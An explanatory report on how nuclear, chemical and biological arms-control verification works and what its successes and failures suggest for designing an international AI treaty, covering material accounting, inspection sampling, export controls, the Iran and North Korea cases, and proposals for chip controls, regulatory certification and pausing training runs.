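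Some countries supplement their national systems with multinational bodies. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, keeps nuclear accounts for EU members and has its own safeguards role alongside the IAEA. Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency in 1991 to check that neither was diverting material to weapons. The agency works with the IAEA under an agreement in force since 1994. Such a body lets each country see its neighbor's accounts directly instead of relying on reports from the neighbor's regulator.

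### Balancing the books

At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finishes with 590 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 590 = 10 kg.

Whether 10 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) is alarming depends on the form of the material the plant handles. If the material is in sealed items that workers can count, such as fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. If the plant handles plutonium as liquid or powder, some MUF is normal, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and equipment.

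The IAEA judges how serious a loss of nuclear material would be against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

If the plant's overall measurement error is 1 percent of the 8,000 kg of plutonium it handles, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The apparent loss of 10 kg is well within that error, so it doesn't show whether anyone stole plutonium. Someone could have taken enough for a bomb without noticeably changing the result.

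Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest states, so the IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 1 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kg, inspectors would raise the alarm only when MUF exceeded 2.33 × 80, or about 186 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when nothing was stolen. The chance of detection would reach 90 percent only if a thief took (2.33 + 1.28) × 80, or about 289 kg, which is 36 significant quantities.

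More frequent accounting helps against a large, sudden theft. If the plant closed its books every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg, and 1 percent of that is less than 7 kg. Monthly accounting helps less against small thefts spread over a year, because an instrument that always reads slightly high repeats the same error every month.

A state can also falsify the records so that the books balance even though material is missing, which only an independent measurement will reveal. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) explains that the agency uses the facility's own estimates of material unaccounted for (MUF) together with verification data, mainly paired measurements by operators and inspectors. The IAEA's own conclusions therefore rest partly on the operator's figures.

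INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as the fundamental measure and adds containment and surveillance. Seals and walls restrict the routes by which material can leave, and cameras record who uses those routes. These measures matter a great deal at very large plants because, as the IAEA acknowledges, high throughput can make accounting unlikely to detect a diversion hidden in measurement error.

The agency also considers how quickly a state could use the material it had taken. It estimates that making finished bomb components takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, but one to three months from plutonium in used reactor fuel, which gives inspectors longer to notice. AI inspectors would need a schedule based on similar estimates. The invented company can train a second model in 29 days, so an annual visit could miss the entire run. Stolen weights could be used almost immediately on suitable chips,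 leaving inspectors almost no time to respond.

An AI treaty would have no equally good substitute for the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a bomb could be made. A compute threshold comes closest, but it would go out of date much faster than a threshold for plutonium. Material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between recorded and measured stocks, would work for AI chips, because they can be counted and the records should match the count exactly. It would not work for copied model weights.

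### How many items inspectors have to check

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a large store. Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants one significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium, has to empty ten of them. Inspectors need to measure enough containers to have a good chance of finding at least one of the ten.

Let *N* be the number of items, *d* the number the state has falsified, *n* the number inspectors check and *b* the chance they accept of missing every falsified item. Any one falsified item escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *d* of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's sampling rule:

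n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

With *N* = 1,000, *d* = 10 and *b* = 0.05, inspectors must check 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^0.1) = 258.9 containers, rounded up to 259. Krieger and Burr note in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* that the rule approximates an exact formula. In this example, the exact chance of missing all ten is 4.9 percent, close to the intended 5 percent.

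A 95 percent chance of detection is more demanding than the levels the IAEA commonly uses, which are 20, 50 and 90 percent. The number of checks needed depends heavily on both the chosen chance of detection and the number of items a cheating state would have to falsify.

| Chance of detection | Checks if 10 of 1,000 items are false | Checks if 1 of 1,000 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 200 |
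| 50% | 67 | 500 |
| 90% | 206 | 900 |
| 95% | 259 | 950 |

Sampling saves inspectors a lot of work when a cheater has to falsify many items, but very little when falsifying one is enough. If a country had 1,000 data centers and could hide a dangerous training run in one, inspectors who visited 259 at random would have only about a 26 percent chance of visiting that one. For AI, inspectors would need other information to decide where to look.

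The rule also assumes that every item contains the same amount of nuclear material. Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is rarely quite true, and show how to adjust the sample. If some containers hold twice as much plutonium as others, a state can reach 8 kg by emptying fewer of them.

A subtler cheat could remove 8 grams from each of the 1,000 containers. Every container in the sample would then be falsified, but inspectors would have to detect a 1 percent difference in weight. They therefore divide the sample between quick tests that can spot an empty container and slower, more exact measurements. Both kinds of test would be useful in AI inspections too, because checking that a data center contains the declared chips is much easier than checking what the chips have computed.

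### Controls on suppliers

National accounts reveal little about a country that never joined the treaty, but that country may still need foreign equipment. Article III, paragraph 2 therefore restricts exports by every member. The treaty doesn't list the equipment, so supplier governments had to agree on what the rule covered.

India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its first guidelines in 1978. The guidelines list sensitive goods and the conditions that a buyer's government must meet, such as accepting safeguards, protecting the material from theft and asking permission before passing it on.

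In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program, the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its export controls to goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Its members also agreed to supply major nuclear items to a country without nuclear weapons only if all of that country's peaceful nuclear activities were under IAEA safeguards.

Each of the 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group applies the group's guidelines through its own export licenses, so this part of the system also depends on national regulators. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the group decides by consensus. It can also make exceptions for political reasons. In 2008, after American lobbying, it exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities, although India had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT.

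Inspectors can also check a country's accounts against its trading partners' reports. Under INFCIRC/153, the exporting and importing states both notify the IAEA of larger transfers of nuclear material. The agency matches reported shipments with reported receipts, down to small amounts. A state that wants to hide an import therefore needs the exporter to stay silent too. The same method could help with AI chips, since they are physical goods that cross borders, but not with model weights, because someone can send them over the internet without telling either government.

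Chips also come from fewer suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A supplier group for AI could therefore begin with a few governments. Each would also have more power to wreck it, because any one that put sales ahead of the rules could reopen a large part of the market.

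## Where weapons inspections failed and what was changed

Iraq passed its nuclear inspections throughout the 1980s while it was trying to build a bomb. IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, mainly fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for all of it. But the bomb program used undeclared uranium in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover, including some at Tuwaitha itself.

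After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then given up. Export controls had missed much of the equipment, partly because few people expected anyone to use the method again. When inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a military base, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

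After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to make a single bomb by extracting the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors came that November and found the fuel in place. The war then stopped the project, so it is unclear whether inspectors would have noticed missing fuel in time.

The IAEA already had the right to ask for a special inspection but had never used it to look for a secret plant. It also had little idea where to look, because most of its information came from Iraq.

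### What the samples showed in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all of it in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plutonium laboratory at Yongbyon and sent the cloths away for analysis.

Laboratories can work out when someone separated plutonium from used fuel. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for every remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation in years is

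t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of 0.05 means that the plutonium was separated about one year ago, and a ratio of 0.16 means about three years ago. The traces from Yongbyon had several different ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once. The plutonium also didn't match the waste it had supposedly come from. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, but couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

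American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea might have hidden the missing waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium program. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is still expanding its program. According to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board in November 2026 that the outside of a new extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant was finished.

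The inspectors caught the false declaration within a few months using cloth swipe samples, but they couldn't make North Korea open the two sites. Their method would also be hard to copy for AI. It relied on the rate at which plutonium decays, which no government can change, whereas a company can edit the logs of what its chips have computed. Inspectors would need records that the company couldn't alter without leaving evidence.

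### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA's members wanted inspectors to check what a state had reported and also look for what it had left out. In 1997 the Board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which a state signs in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement.

| | Ordinary safeguards agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
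|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, nuclear research without nuclear material, factories for equipment such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialized equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors can go | On routine visits, agreed points in declared plants | Also anywhere on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and further places where they want environmental samples |
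| Usual notice | From a day to a week | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |

The wider declaration gives inspectors more chances to find a contradiction. A country would need to explain why it makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant, or why it never declared an import that its supplier reported. Inspectors combine these declarations with satellite images, trade data and information from other governments to decide where to go.

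Inspectors then use "complementary access", the Protocol's term for visits beyond routine inspections. Had Iraq accepted such an agreement in the 1980s, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door, with two hours' notice. The state can protect secrets by covering equipment or steering inspectors around a sensitive area, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve.

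Inspectors often take environmental samples on these visits. Work with uranium releases particles too small to see, which settle on walls and floors and are very hard to remove completely. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle. If a state says it has enriched uranium only to 5 percent and a particle is enriched to 30 percent, the state has to explain where the particle came from.

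The Protocol doesn't allow inspectors to search a country at will. They can't check every declared location systematically, and they need a reason for many of their visits. A state that says it can't open an undeclared location for sampling may offer a neighboring location or another way to settle the question. The Board must approve any sampling across a whole region. The Protocol also gives inspectors little help with the parts of a weapons program that use no nuclear material, such as computer simulations of a bomb.

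The Additional Protocol's biggest weakness is that states don't have to sign it. More than 140 states had a protocol in force by 2025, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia did not, and Iran had signed without ratifying. The five recognized nuclear powers have protocols that don't open their weapons programs to inspection. An AI treaty could avoid the problem of voluntary adoption by making access to undeclared sites a condition of membership from the start, since states that have already joined may see no reason to accept more intrusive checks later.

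### Iran under the repaired system

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. At the time, Iran normally had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building it in secret wasn't necessarily a violation. Iran later accepted a stricter rule that requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. AI treaty negotiators would face the same choice of deadline. A developer can fill a data center with chips long before a training run begins, and inspectors who learn of the data center only when the run starts would have 29 days to catch the invented company's model in training.

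Inspectors who followed up the revelation found that Iran had also conducted undeclared nuclear experiments for years, which did break its safeguards agreement. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, reports that the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and voted to report it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed the first sanctions in December, 15 months after the Board's finding.

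Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 under a nuclear deal with six world powers. In September 2020, as International Crisis Group recorded at the time, inspectors used it to take environmental samples at one of two places they suspected. They visited the second later that month. Samples from both contained particles of processed uranium, though Iran had declared no nuclear material at either place. Without the Protocol, inspectors might never have got in. But the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until June 12, 2025, almost five years later, over its failure to explain undeclared material and activities at these and other sites.

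In February 2021, Iran ended its voluntary cooperation with the IAEA and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 4, 2026), inspectors could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuges, so the agency now can't say how many Iran has. It also can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new plants, though the IAEA considers the requirement to do so legally binding.

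On the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, June 13, 2025, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. In November 2026 inspectors still hadn't seen the plant and didn't know exactly where it was, according to a Reuters account of the latest IAEA report, relayed in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

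The United States joined the attacks on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimates that when the bombing started, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where all of it is. At 60 percent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is enough for roughly ten bombs, based on the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, although Iran would probably want to enrich it further first.

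In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how to restart inspections. Iran canceled the agreement in November, on the day the Board passed a resolution demanding more information. In February 2026 the agency saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the enriched uranium. It asked to check the tunnels, but Iran refused. A second American and Israeli campaign began on February 28 and stopped inspections again.

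Iran argues that it can't give safe access to bombed buildings and that normal inspections are impossible while the threat of attack continues. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. Damage also can't fully explain the lack of access, because the attacks of June 2025 left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities unharmed, yet inspectors got into only one site, the Bushehr power station, in the period covered by the June 2026 report.

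On June 10, 2026, the IAEA Board adopted a resolution regretting that Iran had failed for a year to remedy the violations, but it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The Board voted to make that report on September 9, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and because both have a veto in the Council, action against Iran is unlikely, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). When Grossi addressed the Council in October, Russia and China opposed even putting the subject on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They lost 11 to 2, since the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

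As of late November 2026, the stalemate continues. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but no other facility, and that the IAEA can't conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons. The agency now suggests gradual technical steps that would let inspectors return. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, an Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that they can't visit the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions have been met. The newspaper also reports that in October Grossi had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. This is somewhat reassuring about those facilities, but it doesn't explain the missing uranium.

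Seven of the facilities bombed in June 2025 had contained nuclear material that Iran had declared. The Protocol doesn't address the risk that a state's declarations could help its enemies choose targets. An AI treaty would carry the same risk if it required states to list their largest data centers, with locations and numbers of chips. A country that expected to be attacked would have a reason to leave something off the list.

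### Chemical inspections and private industry

Most of the nuclear plants that inspectors visit belong to governments or to a small, closely regulated industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also covers thousands of ordinary factories. Almost every country has joined, and each member must set up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

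The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or "schedules", which determine how closely the OPCW watches them.

| List | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX and mustard agents | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine, drugs or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and for making mustard agent | Declarations, and inspections of larger plants with 48 hours' notice |
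| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections above 200 tonnes with five days' notice |

The OPCW also inspects some factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, because a company could convert such a factory to weapons production. Before the pandemic, it carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among the roughly 5,000 sites it could visit. At that rate, an average site would wait about 20 years for an inspection, although the OPCW visits riskier sites more often. Companies have accepted this system, which suggests that international inspectors can enter private businesses on a large scale without ruining them. AI inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit but would probably ask for more at each one.

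The convention prohibits making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on its lists. This ban already covered the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, before members added them to Schedule 1 in response to the 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury. Negotiators of an AI treaty could similarly use a compute threshold to decide who must file declarations, and separately ban dangerous uses or transfers of models of any size. The ban would still apply to developers who found a way to train a dangerous model below the threshold, even though they wouldn't have to file declarations.

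The convention's tool for investigating suspected cheating is much stronger than anything in the Additional Protocol. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or beyond the convention's scope. The inspected state can still protect secrets unrelated to the convention.

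No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. Britain didn't request one in Russia after the Salisbury poisonings, and nobody requested one in Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave the OPCW a declaration with serious gaps. Later OPCW investigations found that Syria's forces had gone on using chemical weapons. Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to making a public accusation, and a government that sends inspectors to the wrong building embarrasses itself and helps the suspect look innocent. It may also have to reveal how it got its information. After almost thirty years without a known request, a cheater has little reason to expect one, though the threat might still deter some cheating.

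### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it created no inspection body. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or one of its allies may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then violated it with a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about that explanation for years because they couldn't go and look. Much of the truth reached the West only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected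 in 1989. In 1992, Russia's president admitted that the military was responsible for the outbreak.

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated an agreement on declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheater and would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. Both objections had some merit. Laboratories use much the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and a scientist who removes a few living cells can grow a large stock from them elsewhere, so inspectors learn little by counting the original stock.

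Model weights present the same difficulty, but training should be easier to inspect than biological weapons work. To train a model, a company must run a hundred thousand specialized chips for weeks, and making a biological weapon requires nothing comparable.

### Three inspections or seven

Arguments over how much inspection is enough can prevent an agreement. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could detect many underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed that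 year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required inspections.

A rough calculation shows that neither three nor seven random inspections a year would have reliably caught cheating. Suppose seismologists couldn't explain 100 tremors a year, and 10 of them were secret tests. Inspectors who picked three at random would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test. With seven, the chance would be 53 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union could also have cheated with a single test, which seven random inspections would find only 7 percent of the time. Daley concludes that each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not a product of seismology.

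The Soviet Union also feared that inspectors would spy. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this problem would be worse for AI monitoring. The access that lets a state confirm its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. Better analysis of the monitoring data would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also let them infer more secrets. If states hide more to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of the treaty can cite the remaining doubt and demand more inspections.

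Daley therefore considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Even that would appeal only to governments that valued the warning more than the chance of a surprise lead. Negotiators could make a deal easier to reach by first agreeing on how large a hidden run would be dangerous and how quickly they needed to find it. They could then work out how many inspections that required, and would be less likely to bargain over numbers that neither side could justify.

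### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference, held in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on criticizing Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities had been removed.

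The negotiators had already cut a good deal from the text to get that far. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes that the first draft mentioned Iran's non-compliance with its obligations and the last one didn't. They also cut a paragraph on North Korea's weapons program, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognized nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. When the conference president then proposed a purely procedural agreement to improve future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

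The conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, as Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) points out. This omission suggests that NPT meetings are a poor place to start a separate AI treaty. It doesn't amount to a rejection of such a treaty, because the neglected subject was AI's effect on nuclear dangers.

The treaty remains in force, and its inspectors didn't need the conference's approval to keep working. Yeni Şafak reports that in the previous year they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities. An AI treaty would be more vulnerable to this kind of deadlock, because its technical rules would go out of date much sooner. If every change to a compute threshold needed every member's consent, one government could keep an obsolete threshold in place for years. Members could instead let a technical body adjust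 the threshold within agreed limits unless a large majority objected.

### Declarations, access and response in an AI treaty

Iraq's accounts of the nuclear material it declared were correct, but its declaration was incomplete. An AI treaty would therefore have to require states to declare their licensed training runs and all their large stocks of advanced chips, including chips that are idle, on order or used by the military. Inspectors could compare these declarations with suppliers' sales reports, as the IAEA already does for nuclear shipments.

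Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites without first having to accuse anyone. The chemical convention's challenge inspections offer that access, but governments don't dare to use them. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals until it expired in February 2026, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases. Because each country expected the other to use its allowance, a request didn't signal suspicion. An AI treaty could combine the two by giving members or inspectors a yearly allowance of visits to undeclared sites. Most visits would find nothing, and a government that asked for one wouldn't have to explain why. Governments would still worry about spying, so the allowance might have to start small.

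Responding to violations is the hardest part to repair, and the nuclear record is mixed. Sanctions and negotiation led to the 2015 deal, which restricted Iran's enrichment for several years, but the deal came almost a decade after the first referral. In the latest dispute, the Board waited 454 days between finding Iran in non-compliance and voting to report it to the Security Council. In that time, the invented company could have completed 15 consecutive training runs of 29 days each.

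Members of an AI treaty could agree in advance on the first steps after a refused inspection. For example, chip deliveries to the country could stop after ten days and resume only when inspectors got in. The halt would start without a vote, so the offender's allies could not block it. Governments would also find it easier to accept such a rule before they knew which country would first refuse an inspection. However, suppliers might still ignore the rule, and a country with its own chip factories could outlast the halt.

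## Treaty designs that build on national licenses

A treaty that stops chip deliveries to countries that break its rules needs a way to judge compliance. Trager and colleagues borrow a method from civil aviation, in which an international body assesses each country's regulation and other countries restrict traffic with those that fall short. Other designs would ration chips, let a group of safety institutes pause training, or ban large training runs.

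### Certifying a country's regulation

Countries license their own pilots and airlines, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards, audits how well each country supervises its aviation industry, and publishes the results. National governments also impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's supervision doesn't meet ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign crew licenses only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

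Trager and colleagues would apply this system to AI in five steps.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian models that could endanger the public.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
3. An International AI Organization audits the regulator. It could follow the Financial Action Task Force, which judges whether countries actually enforce their laws against money laundering as well as whether they have them.
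4. The organization certifies the country or refuses to.
5. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and may also stop selling them specialized chips.

Governments would be tempted to leave the last step to others, since a trade ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments would then need to act together to spare an offender rather than to punish one.

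Suppose the organization audits country A, where the invented company trained its model. The auditors read the license, the three commissions' reports and the records of the two pauses in training, but they don't test the model. They also ask what the licensing authority did when a researcher found a way around the biology filter. If the authority suspended the release within days, country A keeps its certificate. If officials knew about the problem and left the model on sale for months, country A could lose it. Neither the company nor a more careful competitor in country A could then sell its services in country B. A manufacturer that used the model to design car parts might lose its customers there too. All these businesses would have a reason to press their government for better regulation, but most of them would have done nothing wrong.

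An import ban on goods made with AI would be much harder to apply than a ban on flights. Officials can see which country an aircraft comes from, but they can't tell from a gearbox whether an AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues mention the timber trade, where auditors follow certified wood from forest to shop because certified and uncertified planks look alike. No comparable system tracks most products designed with AI. A workable ban would probably have to start with AI services and the companies that sell them.

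The aviation record suggests that governments will penalize important partners. The FAA downgraded India's safety rating in 2014 and Mexico's in 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but couldn't add new ones until September 2023. An AI treaty could copy this milder penalty by first blocking only new products from an uncertified country. It is less clear whether anyone would downgrade the United States or China.

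Trager and colleagues exclude from the certificate any AI system built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to take longer. Their plan could therefore start sooner, and they would let a small group of countries begin without waiting for the rest. LaForge and Orr, in the commentary that PYMNTS summarizes, want middle powers to prepare a common position before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. They also suggest that these countries share testing facilities, which would help a country that can't afford its own commissions.

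### Chips as the reward for membership

Belfield also wants an international body to certify national regulation, but relies on a single penalty, denying access to chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced AI chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Each government would do the same at home, refusing large stocks of chips to any company that rejected oversight.

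The agency would grow out of work that national AI safety institutes already do. The institutes would test models together, agree on safeguards at the regular AI summits, and start to monitor whether countries apply them. The agency would try out inspections of data centers only later. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits. The chip agreement would also develop in stages, starting with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number and progressing to random audits of who holds the chips.

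Customs officers could apply this penalty much more easily than a ban on goods made with AI, because chips are physical objects from very few suppliers. But it affects only countries that must import their chips, and it takes time to work. Belfield thinks the largest training runs could grow from 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 2 × 10^29 by 2030, a factor of 10,000 in seven years, or about 3.7 a year.

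Suppose country A loses its certificate when a frontier training run takes 10^26 FLOP. It keeps its 100,000 chips, which can complete such a run in 29 days. A year later, a frontier run would need 3.7 times as much compute and take about 107 days on the same chips. After two years it would take more than 13 months, and country A would be falling behind. But it could still train 12 models a year of the size that had originally worried other countries. A chip embargo is therefore better at keeping a country from taking the lead than at stopping it from training more models of a size already known to be dangerous.

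Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on scale. Control over chips will matter less if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread a training run across many distant sites.

### A treaty with the power to pause

Under both of these plans, only country A's own regulator can order the invented company to stop. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would give that power to an international network of national AI safety institutes. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. The network would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*, which announced the paper, names loss of control as one such risk.

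Country B would gain most from this design, because its institute would have a say in what happens in country A. The members would first have to decide how many institutes must agree to a pause. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 60 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 5 percent chance of mistaking a safe one for dangerous. If the institutes judge independently, the number required greatly affects the chances of pausing a dangerous model and of pausing a safe one.

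| Institutes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Over 99.9% | 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 99% | 1% |
| 6 of 10 | 63% | Almost zero |

Requiring three votes out of ten looks like the best rule here, but real institutes wouldn't be independent. They would use many of the same tests and could all miss the same danger. A threshold that low would also let three allied governments halt a rival's training run for commercial reasons. The network could guard against that by requiring three votes for a pause of a few weeks and six to extend it.

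It would also need evidence that governments on both sides find convincing. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's suggestion to start from the result that would persuade policymakers and work backwards to a practical test. One example is a randomized trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be slow, and any realistic version would be dangerous, but its result would be harder to dismiss than a score on a question set.

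### Banning large training runs

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty would ban training above a compute cap. Scholefield and colleagues note that the treaty's members would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the cap. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and commit members to negotiate over an agency to enforce the ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has a more detailed plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely, while people could keep using today's safe applications. The coalition would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, restrict research that could make dangerous models easier to build, and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty,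 with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two MIRI researchers, calls its numbers guesses that need more study and says such details might belong outside the treaty, as the details of nuclear inspections did.

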